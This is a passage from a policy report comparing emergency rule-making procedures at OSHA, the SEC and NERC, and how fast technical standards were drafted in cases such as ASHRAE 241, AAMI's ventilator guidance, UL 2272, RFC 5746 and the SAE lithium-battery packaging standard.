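| 1977 | DBCP, a pesticide | No challenge |
| 1978 | Acrylonitrile | Court refused a stay |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Court granted a stay and invalidated the rule |
| 2021 | COVID-19 in health care | Unions filed a challenge; OSHA withdrew most of the rule |
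| 2021 | COVID-19 vaccination or testing | Supreme Court granted a stay; OSHA withdrew the rule |

Eight of the 11 standards therefore drew lawsuits. Courts blocked five of them completely and part of a sixth. (The text of the same report lists only four complete losses, apparently because nobody updated it after the 2022 stay.) Only the acrylonitrile standard came through a court ruling intact.

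Eleven cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and OSHA chose which hazards to act on. Still, the agency issued no emergency standard for 38 years after the 1983 asbestos rule, in large part because courts distrusted rules made without public comment. Hazards kept appearing during those years, so disuse this long is a warning sign about an emergency power.

### The vaccine-or-test rule

In September 2021 President Biden announced that OSHA would issue an emergency rule on vaccination, and the agency published it on 5 November. The rule required employers with at least 100 workers either to mandate vaccination or to let workers choose between vaccination and weekly testing while wearing a mask at work. NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*, a digest from the association of state attorneys general, puts the number of covered workers at about 84 million.

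The Act lets anyone adversely affected by a standard challenge it within 60 days in the appeals court for the area where they live or have their main place of business. Challengers, including 27 states, filed petitions in all 12 regional appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule on 6 November, one day after publication. A judicial panel then combined the cases and assigned them at random to the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the suspension on 17 December. The U.S. Supreme Court (2022) suspended the rule again on 13 January. OSHA withdrew the rule 12 days later but kept the text as a proposal for a permanent standard.

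The rule took effect, and within ten weeks courts had suspended it, reinstated it and suspended it again. OSHA had promised not to penalise employers before 10 January if they were making good-faith efforts to comply, so it had only three days to enforce even part of the rule against them. A law sending every challenge to one named court would not have saved this rule, but it could have spared employers some of the reversals.

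The U.S. Supreme Court's vote was six to three. The majority concluded that the challengers would probably succeed in showing that the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, lacked authority to impose the mandate. In its view, Congress had given the agency power over workplace hazards but no general power over public health. The majority did not decide whether COVID-19 was a grave danger or whether the rule was necessary, but its opinion did remark on the two-month delay between the President's announcement and the rule.

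The dissenting U.S. Supreme Court justices argued that OSHA had met both statutory tests. They pointed out that the rule let employers choose masking and testing instead of vaccination, and that it exempted workers at reduced risk of infection.

The ruling did not change the meaning of "grave danger", but it showed that a serious danger is not enough if the measure falls outside the agency's field. Balser (2024), in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)*, adds that courts may also re-examine agencies' powers after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that ended deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Fifth Circuit's view that OSHA decides how grave a danger is may survive, because that is a policy judgement. A dispute over what counts as a "new hazard" is more likely to depend on how judges interpret the term.

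### Six months for a permanent rule

OSHA issued the other 2021 standard, which covered health care workplaces, on 21 June and withdrew most of it on 27 December. It explained that six months had passed and that it could not finish a permanent rule within that period. It kept some requirements to record and report cases, which are based on a different section of the Act and have no time limit.

The six-month deadline was more realistic in the 1970s, when OSHA followed five emergency standards with permanent ones, each within a year. Later laws and court decisions added steps to the ordinary procedure, but the deadline stayed the same. Even under the earlier procedure, there could be a gap between the emergency standard and the permanent one. OSHA issued its emergency standard on acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, in January 1978 and the permanent one in October. When it explained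 the permanent standard, OSHA did not say what had applied after the six months ended in July.

State agencies with lighter procedures did better than OSHA. Virginia's emergency COVID-19 standard took effect in late July 2020, almost a year before OSHA's first, and the state's board approved a permanent version the following January. Michigan issued emergency rules for six months and then extended them for another six. OSHA has no clear power to extend an emergency standard, although the Fifth Circuit held in 1974 that it could amend one without going through the ordinary procedure.

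An expiry date works best when the ordinary procedure usually finishes before it. Six months is far too short for an agency that has averaged 39 months from proposal to final rule. A legislature that wants to keep a short limit could allow one renewal if the agency publishes new evidence of the danger.

### Securities: rules filed with a supervisor

The SEC supervises self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA and the stock exchanges, which write rules for their members and punish those who break them. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code) sets out several procedures for changing these rules, some faster than others.

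In the ordinary procedure, the organisation files the proposed rule change with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes a notice and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, it must approve the change, reject it, or open proceedings to decide whether to reject it. It can take another 45 days if it explains why or the organisation agrees. Proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses one of these deadlines, the change legally counts as approved.

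The SEC must also normally wait 30 days after publication before approving a proposed rule, but it can act sooner if it finds good cause and publishes the reason. An organisation with an urgent but not desperate problem can therefore get approval first and still act within a month.

Some rule changes take effect as soon as the organisation files them, including fees, interpretations of existing rules, matters of internal administration and other categories that the SEC has defined. In 2008 the SEC widened this route through *Commission Guidance and Amendment to the Rules*, expecting more kinds of rule change to qualify. The organisation does not have to show any danger to use this route, so it is an expedited route rather than an emergency one.

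The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days of filing. It need only conclude that suspension is necessary or appropriate in the public interest, to protect investors, or to further the purposes of the Act. If it does suspend the change, it must hold proceedings and decide whether to approve it. For example, the SEC suspended fee changes that had taken effect on filing for a market-data product called cToM (Federal Register, 2021). Until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC could cancel such a change outright and make the organisation start again.

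A suspended rule remains valid for the days it was in force, so a firm cannot treat it as void from the start. No one can ask a court to review the suspension either. Both provisions let the SEC stop a doubtful rule quickly, without having to resolve disputes about the period when it was in force.

### Summary effect in an emergency

The true emergency provision lets a rule change take effect "summarily", without the usual notice and approval, if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, or safeguard securities or funds. The organisation must promptly file the change in the ordinary way afterwards, and comments follow. The SEC can suspend the change within 60 days of that filing.

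The organisation supplies the text, but the SEC decides whether there is an emergency, so an exchange cannot use the emergency provision on its own authority. This separates merit from urgency more firmly than NFPA's two-part ballot does. Unlike an OSHA emergency standard or an ANSI provisional one, a summary rule does not expire automatically, though it can be suspended.

The SEC must consult the Treasury before approving a FINRA rule that mainly concerns trading in government bonds, unless the SEC finds an emergency and publishes its reasons. A new emergency route could include a similar exception, because consultation between agencies can delay an urgent rule as much as public comment can.

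Exchanges do not always need the emergency provision, even in a crisis. In March 2020, during the pandemic's market turmoil, the Cboe EDGA exchange changed its rule on how trading resumes after the most severe kind of market-wide halt. It did so through a filing that took effect immediately, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2020). When ordinary procedures include a fast option for technical changes, people have less reason to stretch the definition of an emergency.

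### Electricity: when the industry votes no

NERC's standards cover matters such as protecting substations from attack and keeping generators running in cold weather. Under the Federal Power Act, they become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject by a fixed date, but it cannot write the standard itself.

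NERC normally sends a draft to a ballot of registered voters, many of them companies that would have to comply. It groups the voters into segments, weights the results by segment, and requires about two-thirds approval. If the industry keeps voting no, NERC cannot deliver what the regulator has ordered.

Repeated votes can improve a text. The papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describe a revision of its rule on the physical security of substations. The first draft received 11.67 per cent approval in July 2024. The next two received 47.37 and 57.27 per cent, and the fourth passed in May 2026 with 79.21 per cent. Each round included 45 days for comment, and the drafting team had to find a text that the industry would accept. The balloting took almost two years, and when it ended no standard from the project was yet in force.

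Section 321 of NERC's Rules of Procedure lets its board bypass a deadlock. The board first used it in August 2024, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*. FERC had ordered a standard for solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through electronic inverters. The standard had to keep them connected during short disturbances and was due by 4 November 2024. Voters had rejected several drafts, and NERC doubted that it could finish in time. FERC approved the resulting standard in July 2025 (FERC, 2025).

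### Section 321 and the cold-weather standard

The second use came five months after the first. Winter storms in 2021 and 2022 had knocked out large amounts of power generation. In June 2024 FERC approved a standard on preparing power plants for cold weather but ordered NERC to revise it by 27 March 2025. NERC (2025) announced in January that the latest draft had received only 44.54 per cent approval, a 2 per cent improvement on the previous ballot.

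The board then took these steps:

1. It directed NERC's Standards Committee to prepare a draft that met FERC's order, with help from NERC staff and industry experts.
2. It required the committee to publish the draft for 45 days of public comment by 29 January.
3. It scheduled a special meeting in March to consider the draft, the comments and the rest of the record.
4. It voted to send the standard to FERC without ballot approval, as reported in RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*.

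If the committee used all the time allowed, comments closed on 15 March and the board had 12 days left before FERC's deadline. The procedure took 11 weeks from the announcement to the deadline.

NERC's board kept the comment period and dropped the need for industry approval, whereas ANSI's provisional standard keeps the committee vote and drops public comment. NERC's choice makes sense when the main obstacle is opposition from firms that would bear the cost, because their engineers can still point out mistakes but the firms cannot block the text. When the main obstacle is a shortage of time, dropping public comment saves more days.

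Section 321 is less useful against a sudden danger. Nearly a year passed between the board's first use of it and FERC's approval of the inverter standard. In both cases the board was responding to failed ballots and an approaching deadline, although it considered the underlying risks serious. Two cases are too few to show how the power affects later votes. Companies may compromise sooner if they know that the board can overrule them, or they may stop negotiating and take their objections to FERC.

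### Reforming the ordinary procedure

In February 2025, a month after the cold-weather decision, NERC's board set up a task force to redesign how NERC makes standards. The board accepted the task force's recommendations in February 2026. The changes are meant to settle more disagreements before a complete draft is ready for a vote.

Under the proposed rules, a project would begin with a request and a "term sheet". Comments would shape the text early on, and a formal ballot at the end would confirm consensus. A new subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee and could pause or stop a project at any stage. NERC would also merge some voting segments and broaden the government segment into one for the public interest. The recommendations also include setting priorities for standards twice a year, according to Mitchell's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*.

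NERC is also improving its AI tools for summarising comments and exploring one that could write a "version zero" of a standard. The drafting tool might save weeks, but it would not have changed the votes of the companies that opposed the cold-weather standard.

The reform has to go through NERC's existing procedure, including a comment period and a ballot. Staff planned to bring the rule changes to the board in the spring of 2027, more than two years after the task force began. Until then, NERC can test only ideas that fit the current rules.

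### The 2026 data-centre standards

NERC has produced a set of urgent standards without using section 321. Large data centres and cryptocurrency mines can cut their electricity use within seconds, and since 2022 NERC had studied many cases in which such loads disconnected unexpectedly. It started a standards project on 16 March 2026. In July FERC ordered NERC to keep to its own timetable and file by 31 December. "This schedule NERC has proposed is not optional," FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

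The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The process took about eight months from start to filing, compared with two years of ballots on substation security. NERC limited the first phase to basic requirements, such as sharing data and studying new connections, and left harder questions for later. It also set up a temporary group of experts, including people from the companies that would have to comply, to advise the drafters.

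NERC intended to cover the period until the new standards were ready with an alert (NERC, 2026), which its board approved on 16 April and it issued on 4 May. NERC urged grid companies to take seven actions and gave them until 3 August to report back. But the alert went only to companies already on NERC's register, which did not include the data centres themselves. The data centres could benefit from the advice, but NERC had no authority to demand anything from them.

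### Acting first or getting approval first

The four procedures differ mainly in who checks the rule and when.

| | OSHA emergency standard | Securities rule effective on filing | Securities rule with summary effect | NERC section 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Grave danger, and a rule necessary to meet it | Fee, interpretation, administrative matter or other listed category | Need to protect investors, orderly markets or funds | In both uses, failed ballots and a FERC deadline |
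| Who decides | OSHA | The self-regulatory organisation | SEC, on the organisation's text | NERC's board, then FERC |
| Public comment | After the rule takes effect | After filing | After the rule takes effect | 45 days before the board's vote (2025) |
| When it binds | On publication | On filing | As soon as the SEC allows | After FERC's approval |
| Duration | Six months allowed for a permanent rule | No expiry date | No expiry date | No expiry date |
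| Main outside check | Appeals courts, on petition within 60 days | SEC may suspend within 60 days | SEC at the start, and again within 60 days of filing | FERC, before the rule binds |

Issuing a rule immediately protects people soonest if the rule survives in court, but OSHA's record shows that it may easily fail to. Judges can strike down all or part of a rule, but they cannot correct its technical content. They may also suspend it before employers have done anything to comply, in which case workers lose the protection and the agency has wasted the time it spent writing the rule.

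Prior approval keeps firms from paying to comply with a rule that soon disappears. It suits measures that are expensive to reverse, such as rebuilding equipment, and hazards that people can contain for a few months by other means. It is a poor choice when most of the harm would come in the first weeks. The regulator can also delay approval, so for ordinary rules it is worth copying securities law, which sets deadlines and approves rules by default when they pass. Approval by default would be riskier for an emergency rule, because a busy regulator could let a serious mistake through unread.

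The SEC's summary procedure is the most promising of the four for urgent dangers. A supervisor that already knows the industry decides a narrow question first, and the public comments once the rule is in force. Anyone adapting the procedure should add an expiry date, which the SEC's version lacks, and require the supervisor to publish its reasons within a few days. The supervisor would still need enough expert staff to refuse a bad request at short notice. If it relies on the industry for technical advice, its approval may provide little independent scrutiny.

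None of these procedures can give a regulator legal power it lacks. OSHA lost the vaccine case because its rule went beyond the field it regulates, and NERC's alert could not bind data centres that were not on its register. A legislature creating an emergency power over a new industry needs to specify beforehand which companies and kinds of hazard it covers. Registering companies during an emergency also takes time. NERC published its first draft criteria for registering data centres in April 2026, and in July FERC still had to order it to file the final version.

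## Writing a technical rule in weeks or months

ANSI's three-week calendar for a provisional standard does not include the time to write the draft. Small groups have written urgent technical texts in weeks or a few months, on subjects as different as ventilators and internet encryption. A committee writing a packaging standard for batteries shipped as air cargo took more than eight years.

### ASHRAE Standard 241 on infectious aerosols

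ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and ventilation engineers, writes standards for indoor air. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, it had no standard for airborne infection in ordinary buildings. William Bahnfleth and Max Sherman, the chair and vice-chair of the committee that later wrote one, describe its work in ASHRAE's podcast *Infectious Aerosol Control*. Several of the exact dates come from ASHRAE slides, and the public review dates come from AIHA's *ASHRAE Approves Standard on Controls for Infectious Aerosols in Indoor Spaces* (2023).

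| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | ASHRAE forms an Epidemic Task Force, which writes guidance for building operators |
| November 2022 | The White House's COVID-19 coordinator, Ashish Jha, asks ASHRAE for a national standard |
| 6 December 2022 | ASHRAE's board approves the project and sets a target of six months |
| 28 February 2023 | The project committee meets for the first time |
| 12 to 26 May 2023 | Public review |
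| 15 June 2023 | The committee recommends the text for publication |
| 24 June 2023 | ASHRAE approves the standard |

The work took 116 days from the first meeting to approval, which Sherman estimates is about ten times faster than usual. The committee wrote its draft in ten weeks. Another 12 weeks had passed between the board's decision and the first meeting, so a body that keeps a list of willing experts could probably save a good part of the total time.

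ASHRAE let the two chairs pick the members, who came from eight countries, and change some of its usual procedures. Sherman compares the working groups to NASA's "tiger teams". Each had one critical task and considerable freedom in how to do it. (European standards bodies later gave a small drafting group a similar role for their late AI standards.)

Much of the content came from the task force, as did several key members. One example is the building readiness plan, a document that records what a building's operators will change during an epidemic. Another is the idea behind the whole standard, which ASHRAE calls equivalent clean airflow. This is the flow of pathogen-free air that would reduce infectious particles as much as a building's outdoor air, filters and disinfection do together. For a filter, the calculation is:

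equivalent clean airflow = (percentage of particles removed in one pass ÷ 100) × airflow through the filter

A unit that passes 200 litres of air per second through a filter and removes 80 per cent of the infectious particles counts as 160 litres per second towards the target. A building owner can meet the target with any combination of outdoor air, filters and ultraviolet lamps, provided the building already has the minimum outdoor air that other standards require.

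The task force had never settled how much clean air people need. Bahnfleth explains that the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable. The committee decided that an hour in any type of space should carry roughly the same risk, then calculated an airflow per person for each type. It used a probabilistic model because infected people vary enormously in how much virus they breathe out. The resulting figures limit the average risk across a population but do not guarantee any individual's safety.

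The public had two weeks to comment on these figures. They were the newest part of the standard and needed outside scrutiny the most, because an acceptable level of risk is partly a social judgement.

The committee also lacked some of the test methods it needed. It had expected other groups to finish standards for testing air cleaners, and when they did not, it wrote its own method in an appendix. It had planned to leave a method for checking performance in real buildings for a second version, but a few members worked extra hours and finished it in time.

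The committee postponed other subjects, including energy use and how air cleaners interact with air currents in a room. It also left it to health officials, building owners or occupants to decide when an epidemic is serious enough to apply the extra measures. This avoided an argument that could have taken up much of the schedule.

ASHRAE (2023) acknowledged on publication that Standard 241 was not an ANSI standard. Sherman said it "probably has some issues in it" and that the committee would spend the next couple of years making it meet ANSI's requirements. ASHRAE's *Standards Actions* (2025) announced a full 45-day public review from 25 April to 9 June 2025. If Standard 241 had been an ANSI provisional standard, it would have lapsed on 24 June 2025, 15 days after that review closed. A committee that writes a first version in four months can therefore need more than two years to confirm it.

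The urgency was largely political. The White House wanted the standard ready as close as possible to the end of COVID-19 restrictions, and the standard was meant to prepare buildings for the next epidemic. That makes the process closer to an expedited route than an emergency one. Sherman and Bahnfleth both expected building codes to take a long time to adopt the standard. One Boston school has met it voluntarily, according to ACHR News' *Boston's Otis Elementary Now Meets ASHRAE 241 Benchmark*, but it is unclear who would pay for similar work at other schools.

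### AAMI's emergency ventilator guidance

In the spring of 2020, hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and companies that had never built one offered to help. These companies all needed the same information, such as what air pressure is acceptable and how much air a patient needs per breath. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices, decided to publish it.

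Four people wrote the guidance: Anthony Ciccarello and David Osborn of Philips, Julian Goldman of a hospital group, and Sandy Weininger of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. They released a draft on 2 April, *Emergency Use Ventilator Design Guidance* (Ciccarello, Goldman and colleagues, 2020), with a warning that it had not been through consensus review. Six days later, AAMI approved a revised version, *Emergency Use Ventilator (EUV) Design Guidance* (AAMI, 2020), also known as CR501. AAMI released it on 14 April with three companion documents (Mezher, 2020, *AAMI drafts emergency ventilator, resuscitator guidance for COVID-19*).

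The writers were part of a 38-person response team that oversaw their work. Seven members came from the FDA, and others came from established manufacturers such as Medtronic, GE Healthcare and Dräger. Some of the people who knew most about ventilators were therefore possible competitors of the newcomers. Including hospital doctors and regulators was a sensible precaution, though AAMI did not report how it balanced the members' interests.

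The four could write so quickly because they started from an existing international standard for breathing-support equipment, ISO 80601-2-80. They marked each clause as required, recommended or unnecessary for an emergency ventilator. They kept the requirements on electrical safety, single faults and protection against hazardous output. An emergency ventilator also had to sound an alarm if, for example, its power failed or the patient received too little air.

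The writers usually gave a reason when they relaxed a requirement. They dropped a noise measurement because it needed expensive equipment and the result mattered little in a pandemic. They no longer required ventilators to work while moving, because a bulky tabletop machine would do. They made the tests for toxic substances in the breathing tubes optional because testing would have delayed new designs until after they were needed. They instead gave simple advice on materials, such as avoiding PVC.

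A reader can check each of these decisions without having attended the meetings, which is a good reason to copy the format. The format also makes omissions easy to see. AAMI reduced the clause on programmable systems, which covers a ventilator's software, to a recommendation and gave no reason. Britain's specification for the same kind of machine, *Rapidly manufactured ventilator system (RMVS)* (2020), gained an appendix of software safety requirements on 26 March. The two expert groups faced the same shortage and made different choices about software within two weeks of each other.

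AAMI accompanied the relaxed requirements with a document, CR502, on what manufacturers should disclose about emergency ventilators to the people using them. A doctor who knows that a machine is less accurate or less portable than usual can at least partly allow for it.

AAMI calls this type of document a Consensus Report. A selected group writes it, and it does not go through the wider review that a standard receives. It has no automatic expiry date, but AAMI can revise or withdraw it at any time. The response team eventually grew to more than 100 experts and produced ten of these reports, according to Business View Magazine. AAMI approved *Emergency Use Guidance for Remote Control of Medical Devices* in December 2020 and reaffirmed it in October 2022.

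In 2022 AAMI used the same type of document, CR34971, for machine learning. It explains how manufacturers can apply ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks, to products that contain machine-learning software. It covers problems such as biased training data and software whose behaviour changes after sale. AAMI and the British Standards Institution published a successor in 2023. As with the ventilators, building on an international standard saved time.

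CR34971 is an AAMI Consensus Report, but it was not a response to a sudden danger. AAMI's definition of a Consensus Report requires an "urgent/immediate need for guidance", but it accepts still-developing data on a new field as grounds, and machine learning could fit that description for many years. The label is therefore a poor guide to a document's urgency, much like the label on NFPA's Tentative Interim Amendments.

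### UL 2272 and the hoverboard fires

Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled electric scooters, became popular in 2015, and some caught fire. A white paper from UL (2016) cites reports of 52 fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, with more than $2 million in property damage. Elliot Kaye, then chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), called the lack of a safety standard unacceptable. His staff were still investigating, and UL and another standards body, ASTM International, were preparing to write a standard.

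| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 29 January 2016 | UL's requirements become available |
| Early February 2016 | UL announces them as UL 2272 |
| 18 February 2016 | CPSC threatens to act against boards that do not comply |
| May 2016 | UL certifies its first hoverboard |
| By December 2016 | UL 2272 is a standard for "personal e-mobility devices", and UL is consulting on when changes should take effect |

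The January date is an inference from CPSC's *Hoverboard Safety Alert*, which warns that no board bought before 29 January 2016 complies with UL 2272.

UL first issued the text as an "outline of investigation", a set of requirements that it can use to test and certify products before a consensus standard exists. Later that year, UL (2016) advertised a webinar that still listed reaching consensus as a future plan, so certification came before consensus.

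Standards already existed for lithium-ion batteries, but a good battery can still catch fire if the charger or wiring damages it. UL's engineers covered the board's whole electrical system. This probably helped them finish early, because testing the complete system can identify a dangerous board before investigators know which part usually fails. The outline covered only electrical safety, although riders were also falling off and Kaye had wanted the new standards to address both hazards.

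The text gained force within weeks because a regulator, CPSC, decided to use it. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Tells Hoverboard Companies to Comply with UL Outline* (2016) reports that CPSC would detain and seize non-compliant imports and seek recalls of boards already sold. This made a private company's outline, which nobody outside UL had voted on, nearly compulsory for a whole industry. Manufacturers would have had some reason to object, but the risk of house fires made the boards hard to defend.

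CPSC staff kept pressing for improvements. In December 2016, after more than 100 fires, they urged UL to bring new requirements into effect as early as possible (CPSC, 2016), and in another letter they proposed borrowing a fire test from the standard for electric-vehicle batteries. In 2018 CPSC's compliance office replaced its original warning with a letter signed by Kaye (2018), a different official from the chairman. Kaye wrote that complying boards significantly reduced the risk of injury and death, and cited a fire involving a board that did not comply. Some boards therefore still did not comply two years after the first threat of seizures.

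### RFC 5746 and the flaw in encrypted connections

Web browsers and servers protect their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). In 2009 TLS let the two sides "renegotiate", which means agreeing on new encryption keys in the middle of a connection. In August of that year Marsh Ray, an engineer at the security company PhoneFactor, found that an attacker could exploit this in three steps:

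1. The attacker opens an encrypted connection to a server and sends the beginning of a request.
2. When a victim tries to connect to the same server, the attacker passes the victim's messages along inside the existing connection.
3. The server takes the victim's arrival for a renegotiation and treats everything it has received as coming from one person.

The attacker could put a command in front of the victim's traffic, and the server might then carry out the command with the victim's login. The attacker could not read the traffic.

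Software companies began working on a repair in private that September. The flaw became public in early November, after another engineer, Martin Rex, found it independently. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the repair in February 2010 as RFC 5746. Eric Rescorla, Ray, Ray's colleague Steve Dispensa, and Nasko Oskov of Microsoft wrote it. The public part of the work took about three months, and the repair was published six months after the discovery.

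The repair was small because TLS already had most of the necessary parts. At the start of every connection, the two sides compute check values to confirm that nobody has altered their messages. RFC 5746 requires them to repeat the previous check values when they renegotiate. A victim who believes the connection is new has no values to send, so the server detects the mismatch and ends the connection. TLS also already had a way to add optional fields to a message, so the repair did not require redesigning the protocol.

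Users were not protected if their browser connected to a server that had not installed the repair, because the attack looks like a normal new connection from the user's side. A browser could guarantee safety only by refusing to connect to all such servers, which at first would have cut it off from much of the web.

In the meantime, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a version in November 2009 that disabled renegotiation. This temporary measure broke websites that depended on the feature. The next version, in February 2010, implemented RFC 5746. Renegotiation was disabled for less than four months, partly because the same developers could also release the repaired software.

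The IETF did not use an emergency procedure. Its working groups are open to anyone and decide by "rough consensus" rather than a formal vote, so they can move quickly when a draft is good and few people object.

### The battery ban that outlasted its standard

A lithium-ion cell that overheats can go into "thermal runaway", in which it produces heat faster than it can lose it and may set off neighbouring cells. One faulty cell in an aircraft's hold can therefore start a fire that spreads through a whole shipment. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international rules for air travel, had no packaging standard that would prevent this.

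| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | ICAO declares that it wants a performance-based packaging standard |
| February 2016 | ICAO's Council decides to ban lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft |
| March 2016 | SAE International, an engineering standards body, forms its G-27 committee to write the packaging standard |
| 1 April 2016 | The ban takes effect |
| January 2020 | Canadian government researchers publish tests of the draft method |
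| September 2024 | The committee reports that a standard of narrow scope has been approved |
| 8 October 2024 | SAE International publishes the standard, AS6413 |

The ban covers batteries shipped on their own, but not those packed with or inside equipment, or the phones and laptops that passengers carry. Cargo aircraft can still transport lithium-ion batteries within certain limits. A slide from SAE International (2020) describes the ban as temporary until controls, including the packaging standard, provide an acceptable level of safety.

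ICAO expected the standard by 2018, but it took about eight and a half years from the committee's formation. The committee had about 200 people, including regulators and manufacturers of aircraft, batteries and packaging (Ferguson 2023, *Status of SAE G-27 Lithium Battery Packaging Performance Committee*). One of its two chairs, Doug Ferguson, worked for Boeing, and the other came from Recharge, a battery industry association.

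The committee had to invent a package test, and it wanted to judge the cells and the packaging together so that safer cells could travel in a less protective box. A laboratory must deliberately make a cell fail inside the package, in a way that other laboratories can repeat, and then measure what escapes. *Validation Testing of Lithium Battery Performance-Based Packaging for Use in Air Transportation* (2020) describes tests that Transport Canada and the National Research Council Canada ran to support the work.

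The finished document, SAE International's *Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium-Ion Cylindrical Cells as Cargo on Aircraft* (2024), is 31 pages long. In its test, a laboratory heats one cell from outside until it goes into thermal runaway. According to the standard, future cells may not fail when heated this way, in which case the method would have to change.

The standard covers only cylindrical cells. SAE International's *SAE G27 Committee Update* (2024) lists two more standards in preparation, one for high temperatures outside the package and one for direct flames. The committee had therefore dealt with fires that start inside a package, but not fires that reach it from elsewhere in the hold. *SAE International Publishes Aircraft Guidelines for the Safe Transport of Lithium-Ion Batteries*, an announcement carried by AviationPros, presents AS6413 and a companion report as guidance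 on "what to do" and "how to do it".

ICAO kept the ban in its rules for 2025 and 2026, even after the standard was published. After the standard's approval, the packaging company Americase noted in a blog post, *The New SAE G-27 Packaging Standard and Beyond*, that no government body had adopted it. The ban was intended to last about two years and has now lasted more than ten.

### What made fast drafting possible

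The fast cases share four conditions to varying degrees: a known hazard, existing research or text, a small group of expert writers, and an agreed way to test the result.

| | Hazard | Material to reuse | Writers | Test method at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 241 | Known | Task force guidance | Hand-picked committee in small teams | Partly available |
| AAMI CR501 | Known | An ISO standard | Four | Mostly available |
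| UL 2272 | Fires known, causes under investigation | Battery standards | UL's engineers | Largely available |
| RFC 5746 | Known | Existing parts of TLS | Four | Available: try the attack |
| SAE AS6413 | Known | Some research | Committee of about 200 | Missing |

Knowing about the hazard cannot explain the difference, because everyone on the G-27 committee knew that lithium-ion cells could burn. Engineers may not even need to know a hazard's cause to write a rule, since UL wrote its requirements while CPSC was still investigating the fires.

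Committee size is a more plausible explanation, but these cases do not prove it. Anyone could join the IETF's working group and argue about RFC 5746, yet four authors finished it quickly. The number of people who write the text seems to matter more than the number who may criticise it. Hard problems may also attract large committees, because people join when the outcome is uncertain and could cost them money.

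The missing test method is the most convincing explanation for the delay. An engineer can write "the package must contain a fire" in a minute, but nobody can comply until people agree on which cell to ignite, how to ignite it and what counts as containment. ASHRAE's committee wrote a missing test method within its four months, so such a gap does not always prevent quick work. The committee's task was easier because researchers already knew how to measure the removal of particles from air, and it could leave the hardest interactions for later.

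A fifth condition is probably permission to leave things out. AAMI dropped portability, UL set aside falls, and ASHRAE postponed energy use. G-27 published its first standard only after narrowing the scope to cylindrical cells. If it had narrowed the scope in 2017, it might have finished years earlier, but a standard that excluded most types of battery would have been a weak argument for lifting the ban.

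The ban may have slowed the work. While ventilators were scarce or hoverboards were catching fire, each week of delay could mean more deaths or burned homes. Once ICAO had taken the batteries off passenger aircraft, delay mainly cost shippers money. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because five cases are too few to separate the ban's effect from other causes. All five cases also ended in a published text. Urgent drafting projects that failed would show more about what goes wrong, but they leave fewer documents.

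### Choosing between a ban, a process and a performance requirement

A body facing an urgent hazard can choose among three kinds of rule, according to how much it knows.

A holding measure, such as a government emergency order, requires the least knowledge. OpenSSL's developers, for example, could disable renegotiation before anyone had standardised the repair. But a holding measure stops safe uses along with dangerous ones, so it is the right choice when the possible harm is severe and people can manage without the product for a while. It would have been the wrong choice for emergency ventilators, because patients could have died if regulators had banned every machine that failed the usual tests.

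A process rule requires people to take certain steps but does not specify the result they must achieve. CR34971 guides a manufacturer through identifying and controlling the risks of its machine-learning software, without setting a maximum error rate. ASHRAE's building readiness plan is also a process requirement. Committees can write such rules early, because they need to agree only on what a careful organisation would do. But a company can complete every step and still sell a dangerous product. A process rule is not working if inspectors find complete paperwork at companies whose products keep failing.

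A performance requirement sets a measurable result, such as Standard 241's clean airflow per person. Engineers can find cheaper ways to meet it, and inspectors can tell clearly whether they have. But its usefulness depends completely on the test. Bahnfleth points out that a portable air cleaner may do well in a test chamber but have a different effect in another room, so ASHRAE's extra method for checking real buildings was worth the effort. Products that pass in the laboratory but fail in use are the sign that the requirement needs revision.

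A standards body with an incomplete test method would benefit from combining the three. It could restrict the most dangerous uses immediately, require companies to assess and disclose the remaining risks within weeks, and add measurable limits one at a time as tests become available. Standard 241 already mixes process and performance requirements, and AAMI used disclosure to compensate for relaxed requirements.

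A holding measure also needs a planned end. ICAO tied its ban to several controls but left the packaging standard to another organisation, which could not lift the ban when the standard was finished. Such a measure should therefore have a named reviewer, a description of the evidence that would be enough to relax it, and a review date that holds even if the technical work is late. The reviewer could also relax it in stages. For batteries, that might have meant readmitting small shipments of cylindrical cells in tested packages while keeping the ban on everything else.

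## How often emergency routes are used

ASHRAE, AAMI and UL all published urgent texts without using ANSI's emergency procedure. NFPA uses its own emergency route so regularly that by 2026 its numbering of proposals had passed 1,900. The number may be that high because new hazards keep appearing or because people find the route convenient. To tell which, one would have to know what is included in the count and read some of the proposals.

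### Estimating NFPA's yearly rate

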